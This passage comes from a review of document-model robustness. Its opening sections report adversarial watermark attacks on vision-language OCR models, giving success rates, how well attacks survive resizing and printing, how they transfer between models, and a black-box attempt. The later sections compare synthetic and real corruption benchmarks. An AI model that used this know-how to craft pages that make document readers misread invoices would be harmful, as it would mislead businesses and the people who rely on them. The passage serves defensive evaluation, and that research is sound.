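The computed changes didn't need to cover the text. In a smaller test on 200 pages, the researchers placed the watermark mostly in the margins and other blank areas. The attack still succeeded on 99% of questions with Qwen2.5-VL, but on only 22% with InternVL2.5. Qwen2.5-VL is probably more vulnerable because it combines information from across the page, whereas InternVL2.5 first divides the page into tiles. In the FAWA tests, moving the watermark about 10 pixels away from the target letter had lowered the success rate below 50% in four of the five fonts.

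The same study tested the pipeline MinerU2.5 on OmniDocBench pages. Its text edit distance was 0.064 with an ordinary watermark and 0.839 with computed changes. To find the cause, the researchers gave the recogniser the altered pixels but used the layout that MinerU2.5 had found on the clean page. On a sample of 200 pages, this reduced the edit distance from 0.847 to 0.072. The recogniser could read the altered text, but the layout detector had failed to locate it correctly. On 37 of the 200 pages, the detector found no regions at all.

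### Why random noise doesn't bound the worst case

A simple model shows why two changes of equal size can have such different effects. Suppose a system chooses between two words by adding up 10,000 pixel values, each weighted +1 or −1, and noise raises or lowers each pixel by one level. Random changes mostly cancel, so the total typically shifts by about 100, the square root of 10,000. An attacker who knows the weights can choose every change to push the total the same way, shifting it by 10,000. Random noise would produce that pattern on average once in $2^{10{,}000}$ attempts. Real networks are not simple sums, but they also combine many small effects.

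However many random tests a model passes, the results apply only to noise drawn in the same way. If a model reads 1,000 randomly noisy pages without an error, the tester can be 95% confident that such noise causes errors on fewer than about 0.3% of similar pages. OCR-Robust's worst-case retention has a similar limit, since it is the lowest retention in 15 preset conditions and other changes to the image could do more harm.

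Average scores are still the right measure for scanner faults, but not for invoices from unknown senders. Scanner noise isn't chosen to fool the model, whereas a sender controls every pixel of the file and could add noise that is.

### Do the changes survive resizing, printing and a different model?

An attack needs to survive whatever happens to the file before the model reads it. Sun, Li and colleagues note in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) that rounding pixel values and saving as JPEG can wipe out small changes. Pintore and colleagues reproduced each model's resizing when they computed their changes, then saved the images and tested them on unmodified copies of the models.

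Resizing stopped most of the attacks on Qwen2.5-VL but not those on InternVL2.5. *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* measured this on 96 pages by limiting the longest side of the image. The figures are again the percentage of questions on which the attack succeeded:

| Longest side | Qwen2.5-VL, ordinary watermark | Qwen2.5-VL, computed changes | InternVL2.5, ordinary watermark | InternVL2.5, computed changes |
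|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original size | 4.2 | 97.6 | 9.4 | 72.0 |
| 1,920 pixels | 7.7 | 25.3 | 10.5 | 67.4 |
| 1,600 pixels | 6.1 | 19.6 | 10.4 | 62.9 |
| 1,280 pixels | 9.1 | 16.6 | 10.8 | 48.9 |

InternVL2.5 always resizes a page to fit its tiles, so changes that fool it still work after one resizing, which may be why a second resizing had less effect. Computing the changes for several sizes at once raised the success rate on resized pages to between 23% and 41% for Qwen2.5-VL. An office could read each invoice at two sizes and flag any difference between the two readings. This would catch many attacks prepared for a single size, but the office shouldn't rely on resizing alone.

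There is little evidence on whether these attacks still work after printing and scanning. Song and Shmatikov printed an altered image of "superiority", scanned it, and found that Tesseract still read it as "inferiority". This single success shows that the attack is possible, but not how often it works. The changes had to be about five times as large as in their digital examples and were plainly visible. Larger changes also made Tesseract more likely to reject the image as too noisy, but current document models may not reject noisy images in this way.

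Changes computed for one model often fail on another. Song and Shmatikov's images did not fool the older version of Tesseract or the engine OCRopus, which converts every pixel to black or white and so removes almost all of the alteration. Some of the 2020 watermarks did fool Tesseract, although the researchers had not computed them for it. For newer models, *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial* gives these success rates on 200 pages:

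| Changes computed for | Tested on | Ordinary watermark | Computed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 Mistral | LLaVA-v1.6 Vicuna | 24.2% | 66.3% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | InternVL 2B | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen 3B | 6.1% | 17.1% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B | 9.5% | 12.3% |

Attacks transferred well between some related models but poorly between model families. A company that uses a modified version of a public model is therefore more exposed than one whose model is unrelated to any public model. Using two unrelated models to read important fields should also make an attack harder, at least if the attacker has prepared the page for only one of them.

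An attacker can also work without the model's parameters by submitting many versions of a page and comparing the outputs. Sun and colleagues tried this on DeepSeek-OCR. None of the nine pages they completed met their threshold for success, and they failed to make the model return a chosen text. But the threshold required the output to share almost nothing with the original transcript, so an output with a wrong total, or even half the text missing, would have counted as a failed attack. On some demonstration pages, the model repeated itself or stopped early. Sun and colleagues describe the work as a pilot, and nine pages are too few to show that DeepSeek-OCR is safe from such attacks.

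## What studies of image classifiers say about simulated tests

Accidents damage far more pages than attackers do, and the main question about accidental damage is still whether simulated tests predict how models perform on real pages. Researchers working on photographs argued about the same question in 2020 and 2021, soon after ImageNet-C appeared, and reached conclusions that look contradictory. Their classifiers are now obsolete, but the reasons they disagreed still matter to anyone designing a test on damaged pages.

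### Two studies with opposite conclusions

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. They called a change synthetic if it came from altering existing images to test robustness, and natural if the images were unmodified. One of their main natural test sets was ImageNetV2, which other researchers had built by repeating the collection process for ImageNet's test images with new photographs. Although these photographs were undamaged, every ordinary classifier did worse on them than on the original test images.

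Classifiers that are more accurate on the original images also tend to be more accurate on the new ones. To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori and colleagues fitted a trend to 78 ordinary models and measured how far any other model rose above it. They call this effective robustness:

$$\mathrm{ER}(f)=A_2(f)-\beta\bigl(A_1(f)\bigr)$$

Here $A_1$ is the accuracy of model $f$ on the original images, $A_2$ is its accuracy on the changed ones, and $\beta(x)$ is the accuracy on the changed images that the trend predicts for a model scoring $x$ on the originals. Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on the originals get 70% on the changed images, and those that score 90% get 80%. A model that falls from 80% to 75% then has an effective robustness of +5 points. One that falls from 90% to 76% has an effective robustness of −4 points, although it is 1 point more accurate than the first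 model on the changed images.

Robustness to simulated corruptions was a poor predictor of robustness on ImageNetV2. Across the models with special training or extra data, the correlation between the two kinds of effective robustness was 0.24, so one accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlation was −0.05 for adversarial perturbations. Only training on larger and more varied collections of images helped on several natural test sets, and it helped only slightly. The best-known example, a network trained with 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 predicted by the trend. Quantity alone was not enough, since another network trained on the same 300 million images gained nothing.

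Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, disputed this conclusion. They collected 1,000 photographs that were blurry when someone took them and compared the errors on these with the errors on ImageNet-C's simulated blurs. They also tried two ways of altering training images. AugMix combines simple operations such as shifting an image and reducing its number of colours, while DeepAugment passes the image through a neural network whose internal workings have been scrambled. Neither uses the corruptions in ImageNet-C. The error rates, in per cent, were:

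| Training of ResNet-50 | Clean images | Simulated blur | Real blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 |
| DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 |
| Both | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
| Adversarial training | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 |

Using both methods lowered the error on real blur by seven points while the error on clean images rose slightly, so better general accuracy can't explain the improvement. The simulated test also put the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of about 0.94 between the two kinds of blur across all ten models in the published comparison. But the improvement on simulated blur was 20 points, almost three times the improvement on real blur, so a forecast based on the simulated test would have been much too high.

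Hendrycks and colleagues overstate their results when they call them a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, given another of their experiments. In it, they trained classifiers to recognise types of business from Google Street View photographs taken in North America. The ordinary classifier misclassified 27.2% of new photographs from the same region, 28.6% of those from an older camera and 56.7% of those from France. AugMix, the best of the training methods they tried, only reduced the error rate on the French photographs to 55.4%.

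### What counts as a natural change

Much of the dispute comes from the word "natural". Under Taori and colleagues' definition, a sharp photograph of a French bakery and a blurry photograph both count as natural changes, because nobody altered either image. ImageNet-C simulates changes in picture quality, such as blur. The bakery is a change in what the picture shows, and there is no reason to expect training on noise or blur to help with that. ImageNetV2 is closer to a change in content than to a change in quality.

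The two groups agree more than their conclusions suggest. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested classifiers on 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and found that using AugMix and DeepAugment together lowered the error from 63.9% to 53.2%. Taori and colleagues analysed the same images and put that combination 11.2 points above their trend. They also write that their low correlation, an average over many corruptions, doesn't rule out good predictions from particular ones. Hendrycks and colleagues also question ImageNetV2, citing an estimate that biases in how its makers selected images account for all but 3.6 points of the usual drop of 11 to 14 points.

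For documents, it helps to distinguish damage to a page from a change in the kind of page. A simulated crease should predict the effect of a real crease, as simulated blur did for real blur, but it can't be expected to predict how a model handles a customs form with an unfamiliar layout. PureDocBench isolates the effect of damage because its recaptured pages have the same content as its clean ones. As with blur, its simulated pages rank the models well but are a poor guide to how much performance each one loses on real pages.

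Measuring effective robustness would also improve the analysis of such results. Subtracting a model's score on damaged pages from its score on clean ones treats a ten-point loss as equally bad for a weak model and a strong one. A trend fitted to dozens of models would show how large a loss is normal at each level of clean accuracy.

### Choosing corruptions that predict real changes

The choice of corruptions matters if some predict real changes better than others. In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) grouped 40 corruptions by whether they test the same ability. They trained a classifier on images with one corruption, checked whether it also improved on another, then swapped the two. Two corruptions went into the same category if training on each improved performance on the other. Five of the six resulting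 categories are easy to interpret: spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained noise and colour.

A separate check on 21 models supported the categories. Across these models, the drops in accuracy caused by two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when the corruptions came from the same category and 0.10 when they came from different ones.

Laugros and colleagues then generated thousands of small benchmarks and compared the losses on each with the losses on five natural test sets. The correlation was higher when a benchmark covered more categories of corruption. For benchmarks of six corruptions, it averaged 0.668 with two categories and 0.716 with all six. It was also higher when each category contributed the same number of corruptions and when the benchmark had more corruptions in total. The best design had three corruptions from each of the six categories and reached 0.748,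 compared with 0.702 for ImageNet-C.

That improvement is modest, and it did not hold for ImageNetV2, where ImageNet-C predicted losses better (0.857 against 0.785). With 21 models, a correlation of 0.70 has a plausible range of roughly 0.4 to 0.9.

The 0.857 also seems to contradict the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for corruptions and ImageNetV2. The figures differ mainly because Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, without correcting for a trend. They state that their models have comparable clean accuracies, but the models range from the small ResNet-18 to a much larger network trained on extra data, and include an adversarially trained ResNet-50. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 had almost twice the clean error of an ordinary one. If strong models lose less accuracy than weak ones on both tests, the losses will correlate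 even when special training for one test doesn't help with the other.

The advice on balance is still worth following for documents. Seven of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C are noise or blur, and a page test that copied this list would mostly measure tolerance of fuzzy or speckled letters. A better test would include equal numbers of effects that break strokes, alter the background and bend the lines of text. Those groups are only a guess about which effects are similar for document models, but the guess is easy to check if a benchmark publishes a separate score for each effect. Anyone can then calculate which effects hurt the same models, and two effects that always do so can share one place in the test.

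### Training images that resemble the test

ImageNet-C's rules forbid training on its corruptions, but developers can still train on very similar images. For *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained classifiers on images made by overlaying slightly shifted copies of a photograph. None of the training images had motion blur, but the overlaid copies look like it, and these classifiers handled motion blur much better than one trained on clean images. Training with altered colours brought no such benefit.

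To measure the resemblance, Mintun and colleagues ran images through a trained network with and without each effect and averaged the change in the network's internal features. Let $h(a)$ be the average change for a training effect $a$, and $\bar h_c$ the average change for a test corruption $c$. The distance between a set of training effects $S$ and the corruption is the distance to the closest member of the set:

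$$d(S,c)=\min_{a\in S}\lVert h(a)-\bar h_c\rVert$$

They measured the distance to the closest member rather than the average because a few similar training examples are enough to keep the error low. When they trained on a mixture of images with impulse noise and images with motion blur, then tested on impulse noise, the error stayed low until almost none of the training images had impulse noise. Across 512 combinations of training effects on a set of small images, this distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the error for 12 of 15 corruptions.

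They then built a new test from corruptions that were as unlike ImageNet-C's as possible, and set the severity so that an ordinary classifier would find both tests equally hard. The error rates for ResNet-50, in per cent, were:

| Training images | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |
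| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the image, perform equally well on ImageNet-C. On a new test with corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C, AugMix keeps more than half of its advantage over ordinary training, while Patch Gaussian keeps about an eighth. The new test is unlikely to be simply harder, because five models that didn't rely mainly on altered training images showed no consistent rise in error on it.

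Mintun and colleagues suggest that similarity may also explain the earlier dispute, since improvements should carry over only to real changes that resemble the simulated ones. They didn't test this on real images. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) calls altering the training images a dominant approach that consistently improves robustness. That is true on familiar benchmarks, but it is little evidence that the approach helps with unfamiliar damage.

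### Are the corruptions in document tests still unseen?

The simulated damage in a test is not new to many document models. WeVisDoc, for example, learned from pages with simulated damage. *WeVisDoc*, the paper that presents the model, cites both Augraphy and PureDocBench as influences on how the developers organised the effects, and then reports the model's scores on PureDocBench. The developers removed training pages that overlapped with the benchmarks, so the model hadn't seen the test pages themselves, but it had seen plenty of similar damage. Going by Mintun and colleagues' result, even a small share of such pages in the training data may make an effect familiar. Outsiders can't check the training data for closed models such as GPT and Gemini.

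Familiar damage doesn't seem to have distorted WeVisDoc's scores much, though. Both sizes of the model started from a general VLM, Qwen3-VL, whose scores appear in the same comparison. Some of the overall scores below are recalculated from the separate results for text, formulas and tables:

| Model | Clean | Digital | Real | Loss on Digital | Loss on Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 66.4 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 0.6 | 12.3 |
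| WeVisDoc-2B | 79.4 | 76.6 | 65.6 | 2.7 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 72.0 | 70.8 | 59.6 | 1.2 | 12.4 |
| WeVisDoc-4B | 79.8 | 77.7 | 69.1 | 2.1 | 10.7 |

The loss on Digital grew after training at both sizes, but it should have shrunk if the training had mainly taught the model to cope with a simulator's effects. So WeVisDoc-4B's small loss on simulated damage, which looked suspicious next to its loss on real pages, probably comes from the model it started from. The comparison isn't perfect, because the trained models have more points to lose and the training changed many things besides the damage.

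Whether overlap between training and test effects is a fault depends on the purpose of the test. A company whose pages are all faxes should want a model trained on faxes, and realistic faxes are a fair test of it. A test meant to show how a model handles damage that its developers didn't anticipate needs effects that are absent from the training data. Mintun and colleagues recommend dividing corruptions into two dissimilar groups, one for development and one for the final test, much as researchers already divide images. A document benchmark could publish half of its effects and keep the rest private. Ink running on wet paper would suit the private half, since the common simulators don't reproduce it properly. Photographed pages can also overlap with the training data, now that developers train on them.

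### New kinds of document

*Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers* introduced RVL-CDIP-N, the document equivalent of the French shop fronts. It has 1,002 documents in the same classes as the tobacco archive's pages, such as invoices and letters, but they come from other industries and are mostly more recent. The researchers found them through web searches and DocumentCloud, a public repository. They estimate that most had never been on paper, so the new pages are cleaner than the old scans.

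Classifiers trained on the archive did much worse on these cleaner pages. The researchers wondered whether the models had come to depend on scanner noise, so they used Augraphy to add some. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Archive pages | New documents | New documents with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT | 93.3 | 78.6 | 70.6 |
| VGG-16 | 90.5 | 66.8 | 65.0 |
| ResNet-50 | 90.0 | 59.8 | 60.6 |
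| LayoutLMv2 | 88.7 | 55.6 | 56.3 |
| GoogLeNet | 87.1 | 60.2 | 59.4 |
| AlexNet | 88.5 | 56.7 | 55.9 |

For five of the six models, the noise changed accuracy by less than two points, while the new documents had lowered it by between 24 and 33. Making the pages look like old scans didn't restore accuracy, so the models' difficulty lay in the documents themselves. Accuracy also varied greatly by class. Every model recognised more than 90% of the scientific publications, but DiT recognised only 41% of the product specifications and the others 23% or fewer. Adding filters to tobacco companies' specifications can't test how well a model recognises specifications from other industries.

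DiT was the best classifier on these documents, but also the only one that the noise harmed much. A test of damage alone would have revealed its sensitivity to noise without showing that it was the best.

*Do-GOOD* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found a similar gap in a task that requires reading. The study tested models that label each word on a scanned form as part of a heading, a question, an answer or something else. LayoutLMv3, one of the strongest, had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 90.3 on the usual test forms. Altering the words lowered the score to 86.8, and altering their positions lowered it to 85.0. On 50 real forms of unfamiliar kinds, it fell to 57.9. The new forms came from the same tobacco archive as the originals, so differences in scanning are unlikely to explain the 32-point drop. But the researchers picked forms that looked different from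 the originals, so a random selection would probably have produced a smaller drop.

An office testing a model on its own pages should therefore start with undamaged ones, because if the model fails on these, how well it handles stains hardly matters.

### Where the comparison with photographs breaks down

An image classifier makes one decision per image, whereas a document model makes thousands per page. If damage doubles a model's character error rate from 0.05% to 0.1%, its character accuracy falls only from 99.95% to 99.90%. But if errors are independent, the chance of reading a 2,000-character page without a mistake falls from 37% to 14%. Real errors tend to cluster around a crease or a stain, which leaves more pages perfect and a few much worse. Curves of accuracy against severity work well for photographs, but for documents they can look flat even when the number of pages that need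 correcting doubles.

A small mistake can also matter a great deal. *Do-GOOD* gives LayoutLMv3's accuracy on pages with a photograph behind the text as 86.27 in one table and 36.27 in another. That one-character difference separates a model that copes fairly well from one that usually fails. Two variants of LayoutLMv3 scored 37.82 and 40.44 on the same pages, so 36.27 is probably correct.

Scores on some document tasks don't reflect such errors at all. Replacing numbers on the forms with other numbers hardly changed LayoutLMv3's score (90.1 against 90.3). This is the right result for labelling, since a wrong amount is still an answer to the question "Total", but it doesn't show that the model can be trusted with amounts.

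A document model may read a blurred word correctly by guessing it from context, whereas an image classifier recognises a blurred dog only if enough of the dog is still visible. A high retention score for a document model therefore doesn't always reflect good vision.

Some models barely use the page image. LayoutLMv3 also receives the words and their positions from an OCR engine. Removing the image lowered its score on forms only from 90.3 to 90.2, while removing the positions lowered it to 29.9. If a tester damages the image but reuses the OCR output from the clean page, such a model will look almost perfectly robust. The tester has to rerun the OCR engine on the damaged page so that OCR errors reach the model.

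The same experiments show that models can misread a form's layout even when every character is intact. The researchers moved some of the boxes on the forms and left the words unchanged. The score of the older model, LayoutLM, fell from 82.8 to 54.6. LayoutLMv3 lost only about five points overall, but it mislabelled every heading. An average over the whole page hides this kind of failure, and so does a transcript score if the missing region is small. *WeVisDoc* describes how an early version of its model dropped the formulas from a photographed contract, although the surrounding text was readable. The model's developers measured errors in text, tables and formulas separately to find such cases.

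Another difference, described in studies of VLMs from 2025 and 2026, is that a misread symbol can spoil the reasoning that follows. Cheng and colleagues argue that this makes reading and reasoning under damage a different problem from recognising objects. If a model reads one price on a receipt as 8 instead of 3, its total will be wrong by 5 even if its arithmetic is correct. Their benchmark scores only the final answer, so it doesn't measure how often this happens. Asking the model to transcribe each image as well would separate the receipts it misread from those it added up wrongly.

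Most of this newer work still uses simulated corruptions. Cheng and colleagues cite several tests, including MLLM-IC, a 2025 test with 40 types of corruption and 34 abilities. Testing more corruptions and abilities gives a finer diagnosis, but it doesn't show whether losses on simulated corruptions match losses on real ones. Taori and colleagues found that varied training data helps most. PureDocBench is consistent with this finding, because its general VLMs lost less on recaptured pages than the specialised models did. However, the general VLMs are also generally much larger, so the data may not be the reason.
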